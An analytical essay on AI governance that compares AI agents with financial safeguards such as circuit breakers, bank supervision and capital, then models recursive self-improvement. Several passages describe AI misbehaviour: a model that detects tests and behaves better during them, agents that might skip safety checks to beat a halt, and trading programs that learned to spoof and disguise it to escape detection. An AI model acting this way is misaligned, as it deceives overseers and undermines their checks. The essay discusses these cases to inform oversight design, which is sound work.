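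Kolt and colleagues make the idea more useful by saying when it should change a decision. They would let regulators act on incomplete evidence, such as interim safety tests, when an AI system is closely connected to others and its failures could spread quickly. They borrow from public health the argument that early action is most valuable when harm spreads by multiplying. If a malicious instruction doubles the number of compromised agents every day, waiting a week for better evidence multiplies that number by 128. If a faulty hiring model instead wrongly rejects ten people a day, the same wait adds 70 cases, which may be worth accepting if the evidence is poor.

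This is useful advice, but it depends mostly on the growth rate, which nobody has measured for most AI harms. Kolt and colleagues also assume that the downsides of early action usually just add up. Paz gives reason to doubt this, arguing that an early rule can push an industry onto a path that is hard to correct with later rules.

Kolt and colleagues borrow a principle from climate and environmental policy: regulators should keep revising their rules as they learn. They examined four AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four could change, but none specified what information should trigger a change. Kolt and colleagues think this flexibility may be an advantage, since detailed rules can't cover every case. The flexibility also makes it hard to tell whether a regulator should have responded but didn't.

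Paz makes a more testable claim, but presents it through an invented scenario without data. In it, a regulator requires bias audits for any AI system that makes hiring decisions. Firms respond by splitting the decision among several components, each of which falls below the threshold for strict regulation. Discrimination survives because the components produce it together.

Suppose an auditor accepts any component that passes women at 80% or more of the men's rate. A firm uses three in a row, each passing women at 90% of the men's rate. The auditor would accept each component, but women get through all three at $0.9^3 = 0.729$, or about 73%, of the men's rate.

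Paz predicts that after such a rule takes effect, firms will use more components below the threshold, and the gap in final hiring decisions will shrink much less than the audited gap. Neither outcome follows from a list that marks hiring as "high risk". Researchers could test the prediction by comparing final decisions before and after the rule, in regulated and exempt sectors. If the final gap shrank as much as the audited one, Paz would be wrong. But a correct prediction would not confirm complexity theory in particular, because economists also expect firms to reorganize around a threshold, as they do with taxes.

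### Food webs and banks

A similar argument about bank regulation took place in January 2011, when *Nature* published Haldane and May's comparison of banking with food webs and epidemics alongside two short responses. According to *Dynamic Interaction Between Asset Prices and Bank Behavior* (2015), the comparison led Haldane and May to recommend diversity and modularity in banking.

Neil Johnson, the physicist who later counted sub-second crashes in share prices, objected in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*. He wrote that a paper plane can help explain how real planes fly, but nobody would board one scaled up to the size of a 747. We know from everyday experience where the comparison between paper planes and real ones fails, but we have little such intuition about finance. Small changes in a model's assumptions, even in what counts as a link or an "infectious" bank, can turn a stable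 system into an unstable one. Johnson wanted the models rigorously tested against financial data before anyone proposed policies.

Ecology had already provided an example of this sensitivity. Ecologists once thought that more species and more connections made an ecosystem more stable. According to *Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (2010), May shocked the field in 1972 by showing the opposite for randomly connected systems. In his model, a system of $S$ species is almost certain to be stable only if

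$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < 1$$

where $C$ is the share of possible connections that exist and $\sigma$ is their typical strength, relative to how strongly each species regulates itself. With 100 species and a tenth of the possible connections, $\sigma$ must stay below about 0.32. With 400 species, it must stay below 0.16. Critics replied that real ecosystems are not connected at random and that May's method considers only small disturbances.

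The economist Thomas Lux defended the comparison in *Network theory is sorely required*. He thought similar patterns of connection might produce similar behaviour in very different systems, though he did not think banks were like predators and prey. Economists had concentrated on individual banks and neglected their effects on one another, and the few studies of lending between banks had already found network structures known to be fragile. But he also called for research on how trading in complex derivatives changes the network.

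Lux and Johnson both wanted more data, and they disagreed mainly about how an untested analogy can be used. Lux was right that it can help regulators see what they have failed to measure, and regulators who had watched only individual banks needed that help. Johnson's warning applies when regulators use the analogy to set a particular rule. For AI, the comparison with markets is a good reason to measure how many firms depend on each model, but regulators can't use it to decide what the limit should be.

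### Epidemics, ecosystems and power grids

Markets are also only one of several possible comparisons, each of which captures a different mechanism.

| Comparison | Mechanism | AI problem it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Each case causes new cases | Malicious instructions that agents pass on | A developer can sometimes fix every copy at once |
| Ecosystem | Populations compete with and depend on one another | Firms crowding onto a few models | A developer can redesign or withdraw a model overnight |
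| Power grid | Work from a failed part shifts to the others | An outage that sends customers to rival providers | A malicious message can spread without overloading anything |
| Market | Prices and losses change behaviour | Agents that buy and sell | Most agents' tasks have no price |

The comparison with markets already uses ideas from the other comparisons. For instance, the formula for how far an outbreak spreads among connected agents comes from epidemiology.

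The power grid deserves more attention than it usually gets as a comparison for AI ecosystems. Suppose four companies run AI models, each at 70% of its capacity. If one fails and its customers move to the other three, those run at about 93%. If a second fails, the remaining two would need 140% of their capacity, so they fail too. The extra load causes these last failures, which can happen even if the four models have nothing in common and no fault spreads between them. Kolt and colleagues describe a related danger, in which two networks depend on each other. For example, power cuts can bring down internet services that the power supply needs, causing further cuts. AI could create such a loop if it controlled the water supply that cools its own data centres.

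The remedies also differ. Spare computing capacity would help the four companies but would not stop a malicious instruction. Isolating agents from one another can stop the instruction, but if isolation also prevents customers from switching providers, the first company's outage leaves them without service.

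## Which financial safeguards carry over to AI

Like spare capacity and isolation, the safeguards used in finance each suit some AI failures and not others. Sanyal and colleagues concede that markets are "not a perfect parallel" for AI, but they don't say which safeguards the difference weakens most. Finding out requires examining what each safeguard needs to work, starting with trading halts, which have the most detailed record.

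### The record of circuit breakers

Under SEC-approved rules, American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* counts only one market-wide halt between 1988 and the start of 2020, on 27 October 1997. Four more followed in ten days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

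A separate set of rules pauses trading in individual securities. The SEC approved the first version on a trial basis in June 2010, a month after the flash crash, and a replacement in 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. These pauses worked poorly on 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the market opened, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% and E-mini futures had dropped to their own 5% limit. The index never fell the 7% needed for a market-wide halt, but the rules halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times.

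More than 80% of those halts involved exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. Most such products are funds that hold many shares and themselves trade like a share. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* traces the halts partly to other safeguards against a crash, which delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the securities that the funds held. Without current prices for those securities, traders had trouble judging what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices plunged, setting off the halts.

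China's experiment with circuit breakers was shorter. C3S, an Indian think tank that studies China, explains that from January 2016 a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index would halt trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move would end it for the day. On 4 January, the first day, the market hit the 5% limit at about 13:13. Prices plunged again as soon as trading resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016), and the 7% limit closed the market. On 7 January the market was open for only 29 minutes, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days.

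CISI blames the rule for some of the selling. Once the market had dropped by 4%, anyone who might need to sell had good reason to do it before the halt. Traders call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it by comparing markets with and without a circuit breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some sell early as a halt becomes more likely. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

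They also examined trades in the E-mini from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely, as the model predicts. The evidence is only moderately strong, because a market near the threshold has already fallen a lot that day, and such days are volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

Other studies disagree. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility rose immediately after the same four halts, but so did purchases of the hardest-hit shares. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, concludes that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise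 the market and delayed price adjustment. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the two Chinese thresholds.

This dispute may last, because there are only four American halts and two days in China to study. The design of the halts probably matters a good deal. Hui Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be wider where prices normally swing more, and China's were not. He also thinks a fall in price alone is a poor trigger, because prices sometimes ought to fall. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts in March 2020.

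### What an AI halt would act on

An exchange halts trading by refusing to match orders. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is for the company that hosts a model to refuse requests to it. An agent that runs on a hosted model sends a request at almost every step, so refusing its requests stops the agent even if another firm operates it. This doesn't stop agents that use downloaded models, or a program that an agent has already written and started.

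A halt also needs a trigger. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) suggests that financial firms combine signals such as security alerts and response times, and cut off models when the totals pass set limits, but it doesn't specify those limits. Setting them would require records of how much the signals normally vary, since a limit that is too tight would keep stopping useful work.

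Halting agents when their activity reaches a limit suits harms that build up from many small actions, but it is nearly useless if the first action does the damage. Suppose a company's agents normally delete 200 files an hour, and it halts them if they reach 1,000. The halt prevents further deletions, but the first 1,000 files are gone unless the company has backups. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. Most AI operators have no such remedy, and nobody can undo the leak of a medical record.

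The events of August 2015 also suggest that halting some agents but not others can cause problems. If a retailer halts the agents that keep its stock records but not the ones that sell, the selling agents may go on selling goods that have run out. To prevent this, the retailer would have to know which agents depend on which, and halt them together.

Halts could even cause a magnet effect among AI agents. Agents have no shares to sell before a halt, but a firm that expects one might start its jobs early or skip slow safety checks to finish in time. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to do the same if it could tell that a halt was near. This is speculation, but an operator could test for the effect in a simulation before relying on a halt.

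### What carries over from bank supervision

Bank supervisors have long worried that banks rely too much on models. In guidance from 2011, American regulators advised banks to manage the risk of wrong or misused models throughout a model's life, since they cannot eliminate it. Nagaraj and Lee review this guidance and the international rules on bank capital, and consider what would work for AI agents. The table summarizes their answer.

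| Practice in banks | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reach and how reversible their actions are | Yes |
| Three lines of defence: the business, a separate risk team, auditors | The same three groups | Yes |
| Review of a model's design | Review of the system's design and the limits around it | Yes |
| Challenge by independent experts | Experts who attack the system to find its flaws | Partly, because attackers adapt |
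| Ongoing monitoring | Activity records and checks after each model update | Partly, because conditions change and a system may detect tests |
| Formula for expected loss | Formula for expected harm | In structure only |
| Reverse stress test: working back from a failure to its causes | The same, for catastrophic actions | Yes, and it matters more |
| Diversification | Using many agents | Not if they share a model |
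| Capital | Limits that contain the agent | No |

Organisational practices carry over best. A bank or a hospital can list its agents and give a separate team the power to block a dangerous one, without any theory of how agents interact. According to the guidance, the members of that team need the skill to find flaws, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get something done about them. A developer's own testers may lack the last two if their bonuses depend on the launch.

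Nagaraj and Lee attribute the failures in the table to three differences. First, a credit model only produces an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and someone usually has time to question it before the bank lends, whereas an agent takes actions, which may do harm at once. Second, the main threat to agents is an attacker who adapts to the defences, while many defaults are driven by the state of the economy, which doesn't adapt in this way. Third, agents have no counterpart to the capital that a bank holds to absorb losses.

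### How risk grows with the number of steps

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt they would then lose, and the amount outstanding. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults has an expected loss of $8,000. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of at least one harmful action, the severity of the harm after any repair, and the agent's reach, meaning how many accounts, records or dollars it can affect.

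For the chance of a harmful action, suppose that each of an agent's $T$ steps has a probability $h$ of being harmful, independently of the others. All the steps are safe with probability $(1-h)^T$, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

$$1-(1-h)^T$$

With $h = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, an agent that is safe 99.9% of the time at each step has a $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, chance of doing something harmful during a task. The chance rises to 33% at 400 steps and 63% at 1,000. Doubling the steps less than doubles the chance, because some tasks that go wrong in the second half have already gone wrong in the first. Nagaraj and Lee write that it more than doubles the chance, which contradicts their own formula.

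The steps in a real task are not independent, because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may go wrong at every later step. For the same average error rate, fewer tasks therefore cause harm, but each of those tasks causes more.

Attacks raise all three factors at once. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a session has 12 steps, and the chance of a harmful financial action at each step is 0.004 normally and 0.18 under attack. By the formula, 4.7% of normal sessions and 91% of attacked ones include at least one such action. An attack also raises the share of the harm that people cannot repair from 15% to 75%, and multiplies the agent's reach by 2.5. Multiplied together, these increases make an attacked session about 240 times as harmful as a normal one.

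Only 3% of the simulated sessions were attacked, but these made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Multiplying the overall averages of the three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, less than half of the true $1,775. These parameters are again illustrative, but the simulation shows why an operator should estimate the harm from attacks separately instead of averaging it with ordinary errors.

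### Why capital has no counterpart

Bank capital works because losses are measured in money and a dollar of capital covers a dollar of any loss. More money can also replace what was lost. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the harms AI agents cause have none of these features. The harms have no common unit, and the protections against them are not interchangeable, since a backup that restores a deleted file cannot recall a leaked one.

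Extra protection for AI also brings diminishing returns, whereas each added dollar of a bank's capital absorbs as much loss as the one before. In one simulation, the first unit of human review reduced the loss at the 99th percentile (the level that 99% of sessions stay below) by about $4,056, while a unit added near the limit of what review could do reduced it by $589.

AI companies do have capital, though, and a regulator could require them to hold funds or insurance against the harm their agents cause, much as drivers must carry insurance. That would compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful. But bank capital also keeps the bank itself running, because a bank with enough of it can absorb a bad loan and open as usual the next morning. An AI developer's funds would not keep a hospital running after an agent deleted its records.

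Margin is even harder to transfer, because a clearing house must be able to price a trader's position and close it. Nobody can price an agent's half-finished work or sell it. But margin can also force traders to shrink their positions as their losses mount, and this useful feature does carry over to agents that spend money. An operator could give an agent a budget of $500 and reduce it after every disputed payment.

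### Harm that no later correction can offset

Nagaraj and Lee also prove a result about irreversible harm. Suppose an operator wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. A catastrophic action, such as a large payment that nobody can recall, costs at least $50,000 and happens in 0.59% of sessions. These sessions all fall within the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least

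$$\frac{\$50{,}000 \times 0.0059}{0.01} = \$29{,}500$$

Better detection and repair can eliminate every other loss, but not this $29,500. To reduce it, the operator has to prevent the catastrophic actions, for example by never giving the agent permission to make large payments. Reaching the $2,500 limit requires preventing more than 90% of these actions, or about 99% in the simulation, where catastrophes typically cost well over $50,000.

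Choosing a different measure can hide the problem. If the operator limits only the loss at the 99th percentile, catastrophes that happen in 0.59% of sessions may not affect the measure at all. In the simulation, moderate safeguards brought the 99th percentile below $2,500, but the average of the worst 1% stayed above $2,500 however much review and repair the operator added. Limits on frequency can also mislead, because even at a rate of one catastrophe per thousand sessions, a service with a million sessions a year would have a thousand catastrophes.

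The proof assumes that human review cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens without this assumption. If reviewers stop 90% of these actions, the minimum falls to $2,950, which is still too high. If they stop 95%, it falls to $1,475, and the proof no longer rules out a system that relies on review.

In the paper's simulation, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions that reviewers examine, and review is what controls catastrophes. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a rule that a person must approve each large payment in advance. It applies to controls that act after the event, and for those its conclusion is nearly true by definition. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much prevention a given limit requires.

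### Traders who game the rules

One could object that all three of the differences Nagaraj and Lee describe already exist in finance. The objection holds for the contrast between estimates and actions, which separates AI agents from credit models but not from trading programs. Knight Capital's program, for instance, sent orders rather than estimates.

Finance has adaptive opponents as well. Sarao's spoofing tried to fool other traders, many of them programs. Kurshan and colleagues describe a simulation in which a trading program whose only goal was to maximise profit learned to spoof once it could place and cancel orders. In another, a program that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise it as ordinary market making. Supervised firms also behave strategically. In 2008, Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before reporting its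 accounts.

Regulators are used to people who change their behaviour under supervision. Lehman, for example, used short-term deals to make its debt look lower on its reporting dates. Nagaraj and Lee therefore seem to go too far when they say that banking has no equivalent of an AI system that detects a test and behaves better during it. But Lehman's managers knew about the deals, and investigators could question them and read their emails. If a model behaves differently in tests, possibly nobody at the developer knows, so questioning staff may not reveal it.

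Stress tests for AI should also account for attackers. Bank supervisors usually imagine a severe recession, but Nagaraj and Lee think an attacker will look for ways to do the most damage with the fewest resources. In their simulation, doubling the number of attacks breached some of the operator's limits, while moderately worsening every factor at once breached all of them, by 1.5 to 2.3 times. Testing extreme scenarios one at a time could miss this combined effect.

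The reply is weakest on irreversible losses. Finance has them too, such as the homes families lost after 2008, but a regulator can express most financial losses in money. The main worked example in the monograph is also a loss of money, a payment of typically $80,000 that nobody can reverse, and a bank could cover that from its capital. The argument that capital has no counterpart is much stronger for leaked records or damaged equipment, so bank rules suit an agent that makes payments better than one that runs a water system.

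### Audits and disclosure

A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with bank statements and invoices, all in the same unit, and last year's figures will not change. An audit of an AI system can become out of date as soon as the developer updates the model. Nagaraj and Lee say that every update should trigger a new validation, which is sensible but expensive if updates arrive every few weeks. Kurshan and colleagues also reject one-time validation, and they want each intervention by a safety control recorded in a log that nobody can alter.

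Records of what agents did are the part of an AI system most like a company's accounts. An auditor can check whether an agent had permission to open a database and whether it opened it. Predicting how the model will behave next month is much harder. Sanyal and colleagues want audits to start from cybersecurity, which fits this difference quite well because a security audit can establish who can change the model and what the model can reach, but not what it will do with that access.

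Disclosure in markets depends on readers who act on it. If a company reports falling profits, investors sell its shares, and its managers notice. A factsheet about a model's training data and known limitations has less effect if customers never read it or have no alternative. Sanyal and colleagues also propose a national register of unexpected events in the use of AI. It could be useful even if the public ignores it, because a regulator could notice that several unrelated firms have reported the same fault.

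### Liability, insolvency and a regulator

Personal liability works only if someone could have prevented the harm and has something to lose. AI companies have directors, so the safeguard carries over to the industry, though not to the agents. However, American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. The designer of the program that discovered spoofing by itself asked only for profit, so a prosecutor might struggle to prove that anyone had that intent. A duty to test and supervise trading programs would avoid this problem, because a firm can breach it without intending any harm.

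Liability should also cover the harm that spreads to others. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $3 million and would save it $2 million, while saving $5 million for other firms connected to its systems. The safeguard would save $4 million more than it costs, but the firm would lose $1 million by paying for it. Making the firm liable for the other firms' $5 million in losses would give it a financial reason to adopt the safeguard, provided it could pay the damages. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of firms under cyberattack, each firm likewise spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the firm's reach into the rest of the system.

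Insolvency applies to firms that cannot pay their debts. An AI agent has no debts, and although its developer does, a harmful product can be very profitable, so insolvency may never stop the developer. When a developer does fail, the court mainly tries to recover money for creditors, and it could sell the model to a buyer with weaker safeguards. Hospitals that use the model would also want it to keep running. Large banks must plan for their own orderly failure, and a similar plan for a widely used model seems a better lesson from finance than relying on insolvency to shut the model down in an emergency.

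A specialist regulator needs data as well as expertise and legal powers. Even with the exchanges' records, officials took months to report on the flash crash and missed Sarao's spoofing. A new AI regulator would start without such records. Sanyal and colleagues propose that it monitor AI systems in real time, which would require a right to see companies' logs and a common format for them. An existing regulator such as SEBI already has such rights over the firms it supervises, but not necessarily over the developers that supply their models.

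### A regulator made of programs

*The Agentic Regulator* proposes a design for that data flow in financial AI. Kurshan and colleagues divide supervision among four layers of software, which they call regulatory blocks.

Each model would have its own blocks, which would check its inputs and outputs and could restrict or isolate it within milliseconds. At the next level, each firm would combine the signals from all its models and could cut off several at once. Regulators would run their own programs to look for patterns across firms in anonymised data, and could send firms compulsory changes to their controls. Independent auditors would run the remaining layer. Some blocks would be simple fixed rules and others AI agents. Kurshan and colleagues want the blocks to differ in design and supplier so that one attack cannot defeat them all.

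Kurshan and colleagues use the programs that learned to spoof as their case study. In the simulation with generated orders, researchers added a second program that tried to detect spoofing, and the first eventually became an honest market maker to escape detection. When training the program that sought only profit, researchers used known examples of spoofing to discourage similar behavior, which greatly reduced it. Kurshan and colleagues would place such detectors beside each model. Another detector at the firm would look for spoofing split among several agents, where each agent's orders look innocent, and one at the regulator would look across firms and alert human investigators.

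The evidence supports the detectors but not the four-layer scheme as a whole. The paper's abstract says the case study "shows how the layered controls quarantine harmful behavior in real time", but nobody ran the four layers together. The paper explains where existing tools might fit. The second method also relied on examples of known spoofing, so it might miss new forms of manipulation.

Standardised data also make markets easier to monitor. Every order for a share arrives at an exchange in the same format, and spoofing leaves a recognisable trail of large cancelled orders. A regulator watching AI agents in hospitals, warehouses and law firms would have no common record to search. It could still look across firms for simple events, such as a sudden rise in blocked actions after a model update, and such monitoring might be the most useful part of the scheme outside finance.

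Compulsory updates could also cause failures. If a regulator sends the same faulty rule to every bank at once, all of them may stop legitimate payments. Kurshan and colleagues want varied blocks so that the supervisors do not become a single point of failure, but variety gives little protection when every block must obey the same instruction. Releasing new rules in stages would help, as it does with model updates.

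## Recursive self-improvement as a growth process

Sanyal and colleagues found no market precedent for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. This is positive feedback at the level of the AI industry, because the loop runs through a developer's models, staff and computers rather than inside a single model. The loop can speed up, run at a steady pace or fade out, depending on how much each round of progress adds to the next.

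### From Good's machine to the research loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Toby Ord quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

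"Unquestionably" goes too far. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The improvements never stop, but together they amount to only about 21%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that he meant changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, rather than changes that only make it better at its tasks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a very strict version, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Good's argument leaves out what Yudkowsky later called the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is roughly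 how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

In the loop that AI companies have in mind today, AI agents do ordinary research rather than rewriting their own program. A developer's agents write code and run experiments, and they might find a way to get the same performance from half the computing power. The developer builds the next model with that method and uses it for research. The same chips can then run twice as many copies of the model to look for the next improvement.

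AI can help with every step of AI development without the feedback loop sustaining itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that more AI participation in research does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. People often disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to a July note from the evaluation organisation METR (2026), some apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own development, some only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and some only to a fully autonomous process.

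*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the disputed term and examines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. Fully automating research does not guarantee this, because the automated researchers may run out of easy ideas. Full automation may not be necessary either, since AI that does most of the research could speed up progress considerably while people do the rest.

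### When growth speeds up

Let $A$ be AI capability, measured here by how much work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. The same progress can look quite different on other measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. But every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so with a steady gain of 100 points a year, those odds also grow exponentially, by about 78% a year.

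Economists who study AI research often start from a model by Charles Jones (1995), in which

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^a A^{1-b}$$

Here $R$ is research input, $a$ measures its returns, $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $c$ is a constant. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g = c\,R^a A^{-b}$$

Doubling the research input multiplies the growth rate by $2^a$. Doubling capability while the research input stays the same divides the growth rate by $2^b$, because researchers have already used the easier ideas.

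Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and an AI assistant makes a fixed research staff twice as productive, once and for all. The growth rate doubles at first. By the time capability has doubled, ideas are twice as hard to find and growth is back at its old rate, so the assistant has brought progress forward without starting a loop.

In a loop, research input rises with capability. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to $A$, so $R = kA$ for some constant $k$. The growth rate becomes

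$$g = c\,k^a A^{a-b}$$

As capability rises, the growth rate increases if $a$ is greater than $b$, decreases if $a$ is less than $b$, and stays constant if they are equal. Each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by $2^{a-b}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the last. The table uses $b = 1$ and a first doubling of 12 months.

| | $a = 0.8$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
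|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.15 times | The same | 0.87 times |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| All doublings together | No limit | No limit | 93 months |

The last figure is the sum of a series whose terms shrink by a constant ratio. With $a = 1.2$, the total is $12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + \dots = 12/(1-2^{-0.2})$, or about 93 months, by which time capability in the model is infinite. With $a = 0.8$, capability grows forever, but at a declining percentage rate. Even this fading loop increases capability about a thousandfold in 20 years.

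When $a$ is above $b$, each doubling in the research loop takes less time than the last. In a chain reaction with a branching ratio of 2, such as the one among the three email assistants, growth is exponential because every round takes the same amount of time.

The date at which the model reaches infinity is extremely sensitive to the gap between $a$ and $b$. A gap of 0.4 shortens the time from 93 months to about 50, while a gap of 0.01 lengthens it to about 145 years. Current estimates of $a$ and $b$ are not nearly good enough to calculate a useful date.

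*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes up the work of Chan and colleagues, who argue that automated AI research could compress years of advances into months. Their central estimates are 1.40 for $a$ and 1.01 for $b$. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the model would reach infinity after 19 months. Neither group treats this as a forecast, and Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

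An $a$ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. As Ord explains, Jones's theory keeps $a$ at 1 or below because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Growth can still speed up with $a = 1$ if $b$ is smaller. For example, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$ would give the same doubling times as the table's last column. But anyone who relies on an $a$ above 1 needs to explain why more researchers would make one another more productive.

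### Why the model cannot reach infinity

The equation treats progress as continuous, but designing, training and deploying a new model takes time. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether growth can approach infinity by a fixed date. If each cycle takes at least a month, no more than twelve fit in a year. Each multiplies capability by a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year.

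Infinite growth by a fixed date therefore requires the time per trip to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord describes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In reality, chip factories and training runs need some minimum time, so the doubling time cannot keep halving.

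A minimum time rules out infinity, but it doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each six-month trip adds the square of its current level, a far stronger feedback than any estimate supports. Capability then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and over 3 million within two years. Li and colleagues also prove that any fixed delay prevents their model from reaching infinity, but growth remains faster than exponential if $a$ exceeds $b$, so ruling out infinity does little to help people who have to prepare for such growth.

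### What slows the loop

Some research tasks may be hard to automate, which would limit how much AI can speed up research. If coding is 80% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes $0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28$ of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make it only five times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at the AI developer Anthropic, where reviewing code became the bottleneck for staff as the company's model Claude wrote more of it.

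AI may also take the easy gains first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, improving it can at most double its speed. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total only halves. They call the result a growth spurt, which would end unless AI started to improve the other process too.

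The loop may also work well for some abilities and poorly for others. Code optimisation is easy to check by measuring whether the program runs faster. A loop driven by such tasks could keep making AI better at optimising code without making it better at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, although an AI that optimises code could also discover a method that improves AI in general.

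Other limits are physical. Some algorithms help only when a developer has enough computing power to use them. In an extreme example by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute of 5 and algorithm quality of 10, capability is 25. Doubling algorithm quality leaves capability at 25, while doubling compute raises it to 100. Good data can also run short. Experiments take time, and some cannot start until others finish. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report for the research organisation Epoch AI in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research.

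Money can loosen the physical limits. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to build still better models. This second loop adds to the strength of the research loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, a research loop with a strength of 0.6 fades on its own, but economic loops that add 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1, above the threshold of 1. The economic loops are slower, though, and politics can interrupt them. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

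### Can labour replace compute?

The most disputed limit is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing to train the final versions of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nearly all the rest went on experiments. A million AI systems doing research might therefore have good ideas but spend most of their time waiting for chips to test them on.

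Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research uses labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$, both starting at 1 and equally important:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The elasticity is $1/(1-\rho)$. The table shows what happens to research input when AI multiplies labour by 100 and compute stays the same.

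| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 100 times the labour | Highest possible with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 30 times | No limit |

The elasticity also changes the growth condition. At an elasticity of 1, research input rises only with the square root of labour, so growth speeds up only if $a/2$ exceeds $b$. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, growth now slows in a loop that previously reached infinity in 93 months. At an elasticity of 0.5, research input can never more than double, so growth must eventually slow whatever the value of $a$. At an elasticity of 2, labour eventually accounts for nearly all research input, and the original condition roughly holds again.

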